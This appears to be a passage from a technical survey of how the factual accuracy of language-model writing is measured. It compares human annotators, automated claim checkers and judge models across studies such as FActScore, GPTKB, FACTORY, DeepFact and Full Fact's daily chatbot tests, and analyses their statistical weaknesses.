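An evaluator can also let the model write freely and check only one type of fact, chosen in advance. Braslavski and colleagues did this with the texts about rivers from their study of popularity. They used a search pattern to find the river's length in each text and compared it with the length in Wikidata.

| Model | Relative error, head | Relative error, torso | Relative error, tail | Error in km, head | Error in km, torso | Error in km, tail |
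|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 7% | 11% | 63% | 84 | 216 | 223 |
| Qwen | 3% | 21% | 80% | 86 | 143 | 256 |
| GPT-5 | 10% | 4% | 17% | 51 | 67 | 99 |

The relative error is the average difference as a percentage of the true length. The error in kilometers is the square root of the average squared difference, so a few large mistakes can dominate it. Qwen's error in kilometers tripled between the head and the tail, but its relative error grew about thirtyfold, partly because obscure rivers tend to be shorter. GPT-5's relative error was higher in the head than in the torso, but the head included only 76 of its texts, so one or two bad mismatches could explain the difference.

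This test measures how large an error is. If a river is 100 km long, the usual check of claims counts one unsupported claim whether the model writes 110 km or 1,000 km. The test needs a fact with a recognizable format, such as a number with a unit, and would be much harder to apply to a question like why a river flooded.

Even when the evaluator chooses the slot, the model may leave it empty. GPT-5 gave a usable length for fewer obscure rivers than Qwen did, so its 17% may come from an easier set of rivers. A fairer comparison would include only the rivers for which both models gave a usable length. The evaluator could report the omissions separately, as an estimate of the mention probability for that slot.

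The test also depends heavily on its reference data. Wikidata listed the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long instead of the correct 156 miles given in Wikipedia. A model that gave the correct length would have had a relative error of 9,650%, enough to add 127 percentage points to the average error for a group of 76 rivers. None of GPT-5's averages is high enough to contain such an error, but smaller mistakes in the database could easily go unnoticed.

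### Asking a model for everything it knows

These tests cover only facts that an evaluator thought to include. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) call this an "availability bias", after the psychologists' term for judging by what comes easily to mind. They tried to avoid it by having a model list its own knowledge.

The method starts with one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The software prompts the model for facts about Bush as triples of subject, relation and object, such as "Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT". The model then identifies which objects are named things, and the software prompts it for facts about each one in turn. This process reaches Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. Later stages merge duplicates, such as relations called "isA" and "instanceOf".

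The process ran for ten rounds with GPT-4o-mini, took 27 hours and cost $3,500. The resulting database, GPTKB, has 101 million triples about 2.9 million subjects. Hu and colleagues found that it contained substantial knowledge of art periods and hobbies, which existing databases don't cover. A year later, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) described a database of similar size, built from GPT-4.1 for $14,000. *GPTKB 2.0* (2026) has 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million subjects, and its software separates things with the same name while building the database, not afterwards.

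The first database was hard to check. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, compared a sample of triples with web search results and classified 31% as true, 61% as plausible, 1% as implausible and 7% as false. The share of correct triples could therefore be anywhere from about a third to over nine tenths, depending on how many of the plausible ones are right. About 17% of the subjects could not be verified. Some were clearly invented, such as a series of fictional agents with changing numbers, and the process can then prompt the model for facts about them. The model can return nothing, however, and did so for about half of the 5.8 million subjects it was prompted with.

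Exhaustive listing reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it. Asking for dozens of facts about every subject raises the mention probability of rare facts, because the model soon runs out of common ones. The effect of selection in the earlier formula, Cov(q, t)/E[q], shrinks if q becomes larger and more even. But the model still picks the facts. It also picks the subjects, because the process reaches only those the model has named in an earlier answer. The database may therefore lack facts that the model would have stated correctly if asked.

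The prompt also affects how many triples the model lists. Without guidance on length, the model listed similar numbers for all subjects, so the prompt suggests numbers based on how well known the subject is. In the resulting data, 860,000 subjects have exactly 10 triples and 66,000 have exactly 50. These round counts probably reflect the prompt more than the limits of the model's knowledge.

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) examines whether the process ends on its own and whether a second run would give the same result. The original study couldn't settle either question because it was a single run in English from one starting point, and the researchers stopped it after ten rounds. A database built this way can reveal what a model will say about topics nobody thought to test, but it can't show what the model leaves out.

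### Do short answers predict long ones?

If accuracy on short questions predicted accuracy in longer texts, evaluators could skip most of the expensive work of extracting and checking claims. Braslavski and colleagues say the relationship is unclear. The most direct test is in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025).

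The researchers chose 600 Wikipedia articles, half among the most viewed and half among the least viewed. For each article, a language model wrote five short questions and one longer request for the same five facts, and people checked and corrected the results. The researchers then gave 16 models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the short questions one at a time and the longer request separately. A judge model marked every answer, agreeing with a human annotator on 92% of the short answers and 95% of the long ones.

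Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right, and nearly all did better on the separate questions. For 73% to 78% of the facts, a model was either right in both formats or wrong in both. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance. If a model got 40% right in each format and the two results were unrelated, they would still agree 52% of the time, mostly because both were wrong. With 75% agreement, the same model's long response would get right 69% of the facts it had answered correctly in the separate questions and 21% of those it had missed. A correct short answer is therefore a useful but imperfect sign that the long response will get the fact right.

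Accuracy in the long responses also fell with each fact's position in the request, from 51% for the first fact to 30% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the growing burden of handling several requests at once. The later questions may also have been more obscure, if the model that wrote them began with an article's main facts. Comparing the accuracy of the short answers at each position would distinguish between the two explanations.

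They also describe a "momentum" effect. After four correct facts in a row, the next was right 57% of the time, and after three errors in a row, only 24% of the time. They conclude that errors lead to further errors. However, differences between topics could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model gets 60% of the facts right on half of the topics and 20% on the other half, and no answer affects any other. Four correct answers in a row almost always mean an easy topic, so the next answer is right about 60% of the time. Three errors in a row usually mean a hard topic, and the next answer is right about 24% of the time. Both results are close to the reported figures. Since the articles were deliberately a mix of popular and obscure, this explanation seems at least as likely, and it fits better with Zhao and colleagues' finding that planted errors barely affected the text that followed.

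The experiment shows that small models can lose facts when they have to supply several at once. It didn't test what happens when the model chooses the facts, because the long request named all five and the prompt told the models to provide nothing else. In a free biography, a model could skip the facts it was unsure of and so be more accurate than on separate questions. An evaluator could measure this by asking for a biography, recording which slots the model filled, and then asking a separate question about every slot on an independent list, including those the biography left empty.

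## How human annotation compares with automated measures

Researchers usually defend an automated score by showing that it agrees with human annotators. This comparison can mislead if it covers only average scores, or if the annotators are often wrong.

### What annotators do

For the 2023 biography study, Min and colleagues chose 183 biography subjects evenly from 20 categories, which combined five levels of fame with four regions of the world. They hired freelancers through Upwork for $15 to $25 an hour and gave each a two-hour qualification test. One group corrected the lists of claims that InstructGPT had extracted. Another group, whose members listed fact-checking among their skills, searched English Wikipedia and marked each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. Each fact-checker checked all three systems' biographies of the same person, which saved time.

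If the $4 cost of annotating each response went entirely to wages, it paid for 10 to 16 minutes of an annotator's time on a text with 26 to 41 claims, or roughly 15 to 35 seconds per claim.

A second annotator labelled 10% of the data. The two agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Some of this agreement would happen by chance, and more of it when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and e the agreement expected by chance,

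kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

A kappa of 0 means the annotators' agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. Calculated from the published shares of the three labels, kappa is about 0.93 for InstructGPT, 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for PerplexityAI, the most accurate system.

Min and colleagues found that about 70% of the disagreements concerned debatable claims, such as whether the actor Chadwick Boseman was "a producer" when he had produced a single music video. Another 21% were annotator mistakes. For example, one annotator missed that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, because the fact was in a table on the England team's page. Extra annotators would catch most of these mistakes but wouldn't settle the debatable claims.

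The annotators also relied on Wikipedia, so they could mark a claim unsupported even if other sources supported it. The researchers took 30 ChatGPT claims about little-known people that had been marked unsupported and searched the whole web for evidence. They found support for three, including one about a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

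### An automated estimate of the same score

To avoid the cost of annotation, Min and colleagues built several automated estimators. In the basic version, a judge model checks the claim against five passages from the person's Wikipedia page. A second method, nonparametric probability (NP), hides each token of the claim in turn and has a model with access to a body of text predict it. NP accepts the claim if the average probability of the correct tokens is high enough. A combined version accepts a claim only if both methods do.

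The table shows the estimated scores, with the gap to the human score in brackets. The LLaMA judge is a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions.

| Estimator | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| LLaMA, no passages | 49.6% (7.1) | 50.5% (7.8) | 36.8% (34.7) |
| LLaMA with passages | 56.6% (14.1) | 75.4% (17.1) | 71.6% (0.1) |
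| LLaMA with passages and NP | 41.1% (1.4) | 58.7% (0.4) | 61.6% (9.9) |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% (5.1) | 65.1% (6.8) | 72.3% (0.8) |
| ChatGPT with passages and NP | 37.3% (5.2) | 53.6% (4.7) | 62.8% (8.7) |
| Random labels | 50.0% (7.5) | 50.0% (8.3) | 50.0% (21.5) |

Min and colleagues report an error below 2%, but achieving it requires different estimators for different systems. LLaMA with passages and NP is very accurate on InstructGPT and ChatGPT but scores PerplexityAI ten points too low. Someone evaluating a new model has no human score to help them choose an estimator. Min and colleagues suggest running two and reporting how well they correlate. Across 13 sets of biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand, their two best estimators had a correlation of 0.99. This supports the rough ranking of the models but not the scores themselves, since two estimators can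 be highly correlated and both be wrong.

The gap between the automated and human scores is also a lenient test. On InstructGPT and ChatGPT output, random labels came closer to the human score than LLaMA with passages did, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose 60 of 100 claims are supported. A judge that wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others makes 20 errors but still reports 60%, while a judge whose only errors are eight wrongly accepted claims reports 68%.

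Min and colleagues therefore also scored the judges' individual verdicts using F1, the harmonic mean of the share of rejected claims that deserved rejection and the share of unsupported claims that the judge rejected. On ChatGPT's biographies, ChatGPT with passages had an F1 of 80.2%, and LLaMA with passages and NP had 70.5%. ChatGPT's estimated score was nevertheless further from the human score, because most of its errors were wrong acceptances, which raised the estimate. About 41% of the claims in these biographies were unsupported, so LLaMA's F1 implies that roughly a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, even though its estimated score was within half a point of the human one.

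How well the errors cancel depends on the model under test. Let π be the true precision, r the share of supported claims that the judge wrongly rejects and a the share of unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts. Then

measured precision = π(1 − r) + (1 − π)a

The figures for LLaMA with NP on ChatGPT's biographies imply that it rejects about 20% of supported facts (r) and accepts about 30% of unsupported ones (a). These errors cancel when true precision is 60%, which is close to ChatGPT's actual score. At PerplexityAI's 71.5%, the formula predicts an estimate of about 66%, and the actual estimate was even lower. For a model with a true precision of 95%, the same judge would give an estimate of about 78%. A small gap between estimated and true precision on 2023 models therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap on much more accurate ones.

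Rankings are less fragile because, if r and a are the same for every model, the measured score always rises with the true score. In this case, though, it rises by only half a point for each point the true score rises.

### Free writing after a strong lead-in

To find out whether FACTOR's likelihood rankings predict what a model writes, Muhlgay and colleagues checked free continuations by hand. They took pairs of true and false sentences from the Wikipedia items and gave a model the preceding passage, followed by the words the two sentences share before they diverge. In the Donne example, the tested fact is that he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu, and in one false version he declines the post, so the model continued from "After completing his term, he". The researchers then marked each continuation as true, false or neutral about the tested fact.

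They chose GPT-J and OPT-66B, which perplexity and FACTOR had ranked in opposite orders. For each model, they took 100 pairs of true and false sentences that the model had ranked correctly and 100 that it had ranked wrongly, and collected three continuations per pair, or 1,200 in all. They discarded 14.5% because the text was malformed or the false sentence didn't contradict the true one. The "all" rows weight the two groups by how common each is in the full test.

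| Model | Pairs | Neutral | True | True, leaving out neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Ranked correctly | 62.4% | 11.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-J | Ranked wrongly | 48.8% | 5.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-J | All | 59.5% | 10.0% | 24.8% |
| OPT-66B | Ranked correctly | 54.1% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
| OPT-66B | Ranked wrongly | 55.1% | 2.1% | 4.6% |
| OPT-66B | All | 54.3% | 17.7% | 38.8% |

Even with this lead-in, more than half of the continuations were neutral. A biography prompt has no such lead-in, so the mention probability of a fact like Donne's appointment is probably lower.

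The neutral continuations can also help show whether models avoid facts they are likely to get wrong. GPT-J's continuations were neutral more often for pairs it had ranked correctly than for pairs it had ranked wrongly, and OPT-66B's were neutral about equally often for both, so neither model shows any sign of this avoidance. Assistants trained to abstain may behave differently.

Among continuations that addressed the fact, OPT-66B was right 38.8% of the time and GPT-J 24.8%. FACTOR had put the two models in this order and perplexity had not, but the four-point gap in their FACTOR scores gave little indication of how large the difference was. The averages in the table imply that both models had ranked about four pairs in five correctly. OPT-66B's advantage came entirely from those pairs, where its continuations were right much more often. GPT-J did slightly better on the pairs they had ranked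 wrongly.

This is only one comparison between two models, and chance alone would have predicted their order half the time. Each percentage for a single group in the last column is based on only about 100 to 130 continuations, up to three of them from the same passage. The models date from 2021 and 2022 and had no training as assistants, so they could not decline, search or reason before writing. The result within each model is more reliable. GPT-J was about three times as likely to write the truth on pairs it had ranked correctly, and OPT-66B about ten times. This is good evidence that the likelihood ranking of a fact is related to what a base model writes about it. The experiment can't establish whether FACTOR would rank today's assistants correctly.

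### Checkers and annotators on everyday questions

Biographies are easier to judge than much of what people ask chatbots. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had annotators check four models' answers to 40 FactBench prompts, each on a different topic. Their checker, VERIFY, split the 160 answers into 4,467 claims. Three annotators, working in pairs, searched Google and marked each claim as factual or "other", which covered false and undecidable claims.

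The two annotators agreed on 85.9% of the claims, close to the 88% agreement on PerplexityAI's biographies. But kappa was only 0.57, because most of the claims were factual and annotators would often have agreed by chance. A claim counted as factual only if both annotators judged it factual, so every disagreement counted against the model that wrote the claim.

The researchers then ran four checkers on the claims that both annotators considered verifiable and self-contained. VERIFY's results for each answer correlated more closely with the annotators' than those of FActScore, SAFE and Factcheck-GPT did. But Factcheck-GPT, an older method, was generally more accurate. The annotators agreed with 84.6% of its decisions to accept a claim, compared with 75.1% for VERIFY.

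Automated scores can correlate with human scores and still differ from them, because correlation ignores consistent bias. A checker that rejected a fifth of the true claims in every answer, and made no other errors, would correlate perfectly with the annotators. When VERIFY finds no clear evidence for or against a claim, it labels the claim undecidable, while Factcheck-GPT relies on its judge model's internal knowledge. Two annotators judged 57% of a set of 570 claims that VERIFY had labeled undecidable to be factual. The share was 68% for claims generated by GPT-4o and 51% for those generated by Llama-3.1-405B. Treating "undecidable" as "unsupported" therefore penalizes true claims, and does so at different rates for different models.

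Relying on a model's memory to check claims also carries risks. One answer described "Prompt Engineering" as a platform for testing prompts, when it is a technique. Factcheck-GPT accepted the claim and VERIFY rejected it. The results aren't fully comparable, because VERIFY used Llama-3-70B as its judge and the other three methods used the older GPT-3.5.

The choice of checker greatly affects the results. GPT-4o's precision on FactBench's hard prompts was 57% with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with VERIFY and 87% with Factcheck-GPT. FActScore also ranked Llama-3.1-70B slightly above GPT-4o, while the other three ranked GPT-4o first.

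For *FACTORY*, Chen and colleagues had people produce the final scores. Annotators judged 100 randomly chosen sentences for each combination of six models and four sets of prompts. They could correct the extracted claims before searching the web for evidence. Each sentence took about 12 minutes, several times as long as in the biography study, so the work took roughly 480 hours in total.

VeriScore helped select the *FACTORY* prompts, so the prompts might have looked hard only because of a weakness in VeriScore. This is unlikely, because human annotators still measured a precision of only about 60% on the hard subset. The human scores are less useful for ranking the models, because at 60% precision a sample of 100 sentences has a margin of error of about ten points.

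People also found faults in the prompts. Annotators edited or rejected about 20% of the candidate prompts for *FACTORY*, spending about five minutes on each. In the older prompt sets, Chen and colleagues found a question about the role of the United States in the Treaty of Tordesillas, which Spain and Portugal signed in 1494. Another prompt asked for the latest 50 versions of the Linux kernel, a list that keeps changing. A checker given only the extracted claims would count a poor answer to either prompt as the model's failure.

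### Checking claims about one's own life

Annotators can judge a claim only as well as their sources allow. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a software researcher with a modest public profile, avoided this limit by asking models for a biography of himself. Of the 33 models, which gave one response each, 13 made no false statements and the worst made at least 10.

Some models gave the wrong birth year or doctoral supervisor, errors that a good search might have revealed. Grok 4 also wrote that Monperrus was interested in photography. He knows this is false, but an outside checker could only report finding no evidence for it.

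The ranking counts errors without regard to how much each model wrote, so it favors short and cautious answers. The shortest response came from gpt-5-nano, which made no errors. The longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was about eight times as long and had the most errors. Six of the 13 error-free models used phrases such as "I don't have", as did six of the other 20. The count can still contain mistakes even with perfect knowledge of the facts. The report gives GPT-4 eight false statements in one part and seven in another.

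Monperrus also tested whether judge models could replace him. Each judge received a biography and a list of all the false statements he had found in any model's response, and had to identify which of them appeared in that biography.

| Judge model | Share of flagged statements that were correct matches | Share of known false statements found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 34% | 0.29 |
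| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.93 |

The judges' F1 of 0.93 measures how well they matched text to a list of known errors, so it isn't evidence of near-human fact-checking. Even with the list, Gemini 3 Pro missed about one false statement in eight. Monperrus points out that this method can't detect a falsehood that isn't already on the list. A new model will probably invent new falsehoods, so someone who knows the subject still has to read its answers.

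### How OpenAI checked its own grader

Developers have plenty of realistic prompts but no list of correct answers. To measure hallucination without one, OpenAI collected prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and used a judge model with web access to extract the claims from each response and look for major and minor errors (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). People then assessed the extracted claims independently.

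OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the results for two GPT-5 models and their predecessors, o3 and GPT-4o.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column helps check whether the newer models made fewer errors just because they made fewer claims. They made slightly fewer claims, but their errors fell much more. The figures imply about 0.3 incorrect claims per response for gpt-5-thinking, compared with 1.1 for o3, and about 0.6 for gpt-5-main, compared with 1.0 for GPT-4o.

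The human annotators and the grader agreed on 75% of the claims. They disagreed on the other 25%, which is about twice the highest error rate in the table. OpenAI staff inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that the annotators had missed. This gave the staff confidence in the grader.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the people checked a random sample of claims, and the grader marked 10% of them as wrong, errors that only the grader caught could account for at most 10 of the 25 points of disagreement. In the other points, at least 15, the people would have rejected claims that the grader accepted. The sample may have contained an unusually large share of flagged claims, but the card doesn't give its size or make-up. Inspecting only the disagreements also misses every claim that the people and the grader both misjudged.

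The 75% figure applies only to the grader for ChatGPT conversations. For LongFact and biography prompts, OpenAI used o3 to list the claims and check them on the web in batches of ten. o3 was also one of the models under test, so it graded its own answers.

### Experts checking research reports

Human error becomes a larger problem when the text is technical. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check long reports written by AI research agents. Each specialist proposed six research questions in areas where they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. From the resulting reports, they then picked the three they felt most confident judging.

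A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made the false ones by altering sentences from real reports, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. For the true ones, they chose narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly, or 87 of the 143 in the test set. Of those claims, 120 were false, so a person who rejected everything would have scored 84%. The specialists caught 64 of the 120 planted errors if they recognized every true claim, and 87 if they recognized none. They therefore missed between 28% and 47% of the errors.

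Huang and colleagues then showed the specialists an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and let them revise their own. The published percentages correspond to these counts for the first round:

| Specialist's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Claims | Specialist right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

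The agent alone was right on 104 claims (73%), and the specialists were right on 115 (80%) after revising their verdicts. They accepted most of the agent's good corrections and resisted most of its mistakes. But when both the specialists and the agent had been wrong, the specialists never found the error on review. Two more rounds with stronger agents raised the specialists' accuracy to 85.3% and then 90.9%. Some of this gain may have come from the specialists looking at the same claims again. The planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make on their own.

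The complete benchmark took over 400 hours of expert work. On the test reports, the experts spent about two thirds of their time on the first, unaided pass, so the reviews that produced the large gain in accuracy were comparatively quick.

Older automated checkers did badly on this material. On the 621 test claims, VeriScore, Factcheck-GPT, SAFE and a similar method called FIRE were 52.5% to 58.5% accurate, whereas marking every claim as supported would have been about 59% accurate. VeriScore accepted only 37% of the supported claims. These methods look for a short passage that confirms a claim, but the evidence for a research finding is often spread across a whole paper.

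The researchers' own agent, DeepFact-Eval, reads retrieved documents and asks follow-up questions about them. With GPT-4.1, it was 83.4% accurate and cost $1.16 per claim. With GPT-5, it was 87.2% accurate. This comparison is probably biased in its favor, because the specialists settled the final labels while reviewing verdicts from the same agent.

DeepFact-Eval also disagreed with many human labels in older test sets. After Huang and colleagues re-examined those cases, its accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and from 82.0% to 93.0% on Factcheck-Bench. Re-examining only the disagreements can raise a checker's score but never lower it, for the same reason as in OpenAI's validation. Still, the re-examination shows that the original annotators made many errors.

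### The same questions every day

Most human studies ask annotators to judge each claim. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, judges whole answers by the editorial standards it applies to politicians and the media. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026) reports on ten weeks of putting the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers annotated the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

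Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. One common fault was presenting outdated information as current. A judge model can easily miss this, because an old official page may fully support last year's figure. Detecting the error requires evidence that a newer page exists.

Several chatbots also gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. For example, though this case isn't from the benchmark, patients pay for prescriptions in England but not in the other three nations. If a chatbot says that patients pay without saying where, a judge could find an English source and mark the claim as supported. The list of extracted claims includes only what the chatbot wrote, so no one checks what it left out.

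Asking a chatbot the same question every day reveals faults that asking once can miss. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer on one day in five, an evaluator who asks once has an 80% chance of seeing a correct answer. Full Fact found a handful of clear consistency failures, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

Ten weeks of daily answers to 22 questions provide a lot of information about those questions but little about any others. If a chatbot had trouble with 4 of the 22, or 18%, the 95% confidence interval for its rate of trouble on similar questions would run from about 5% to 40%. Asking the same questions for another ten weeks would hardly narrow it. The interval also assumes that the questions are a random sample, but fact-checkers chose them for their public importance. These questions can't show how often a chatbot invents details about an obscure river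 or a minor politician, since such subjects are rarely debated in public.
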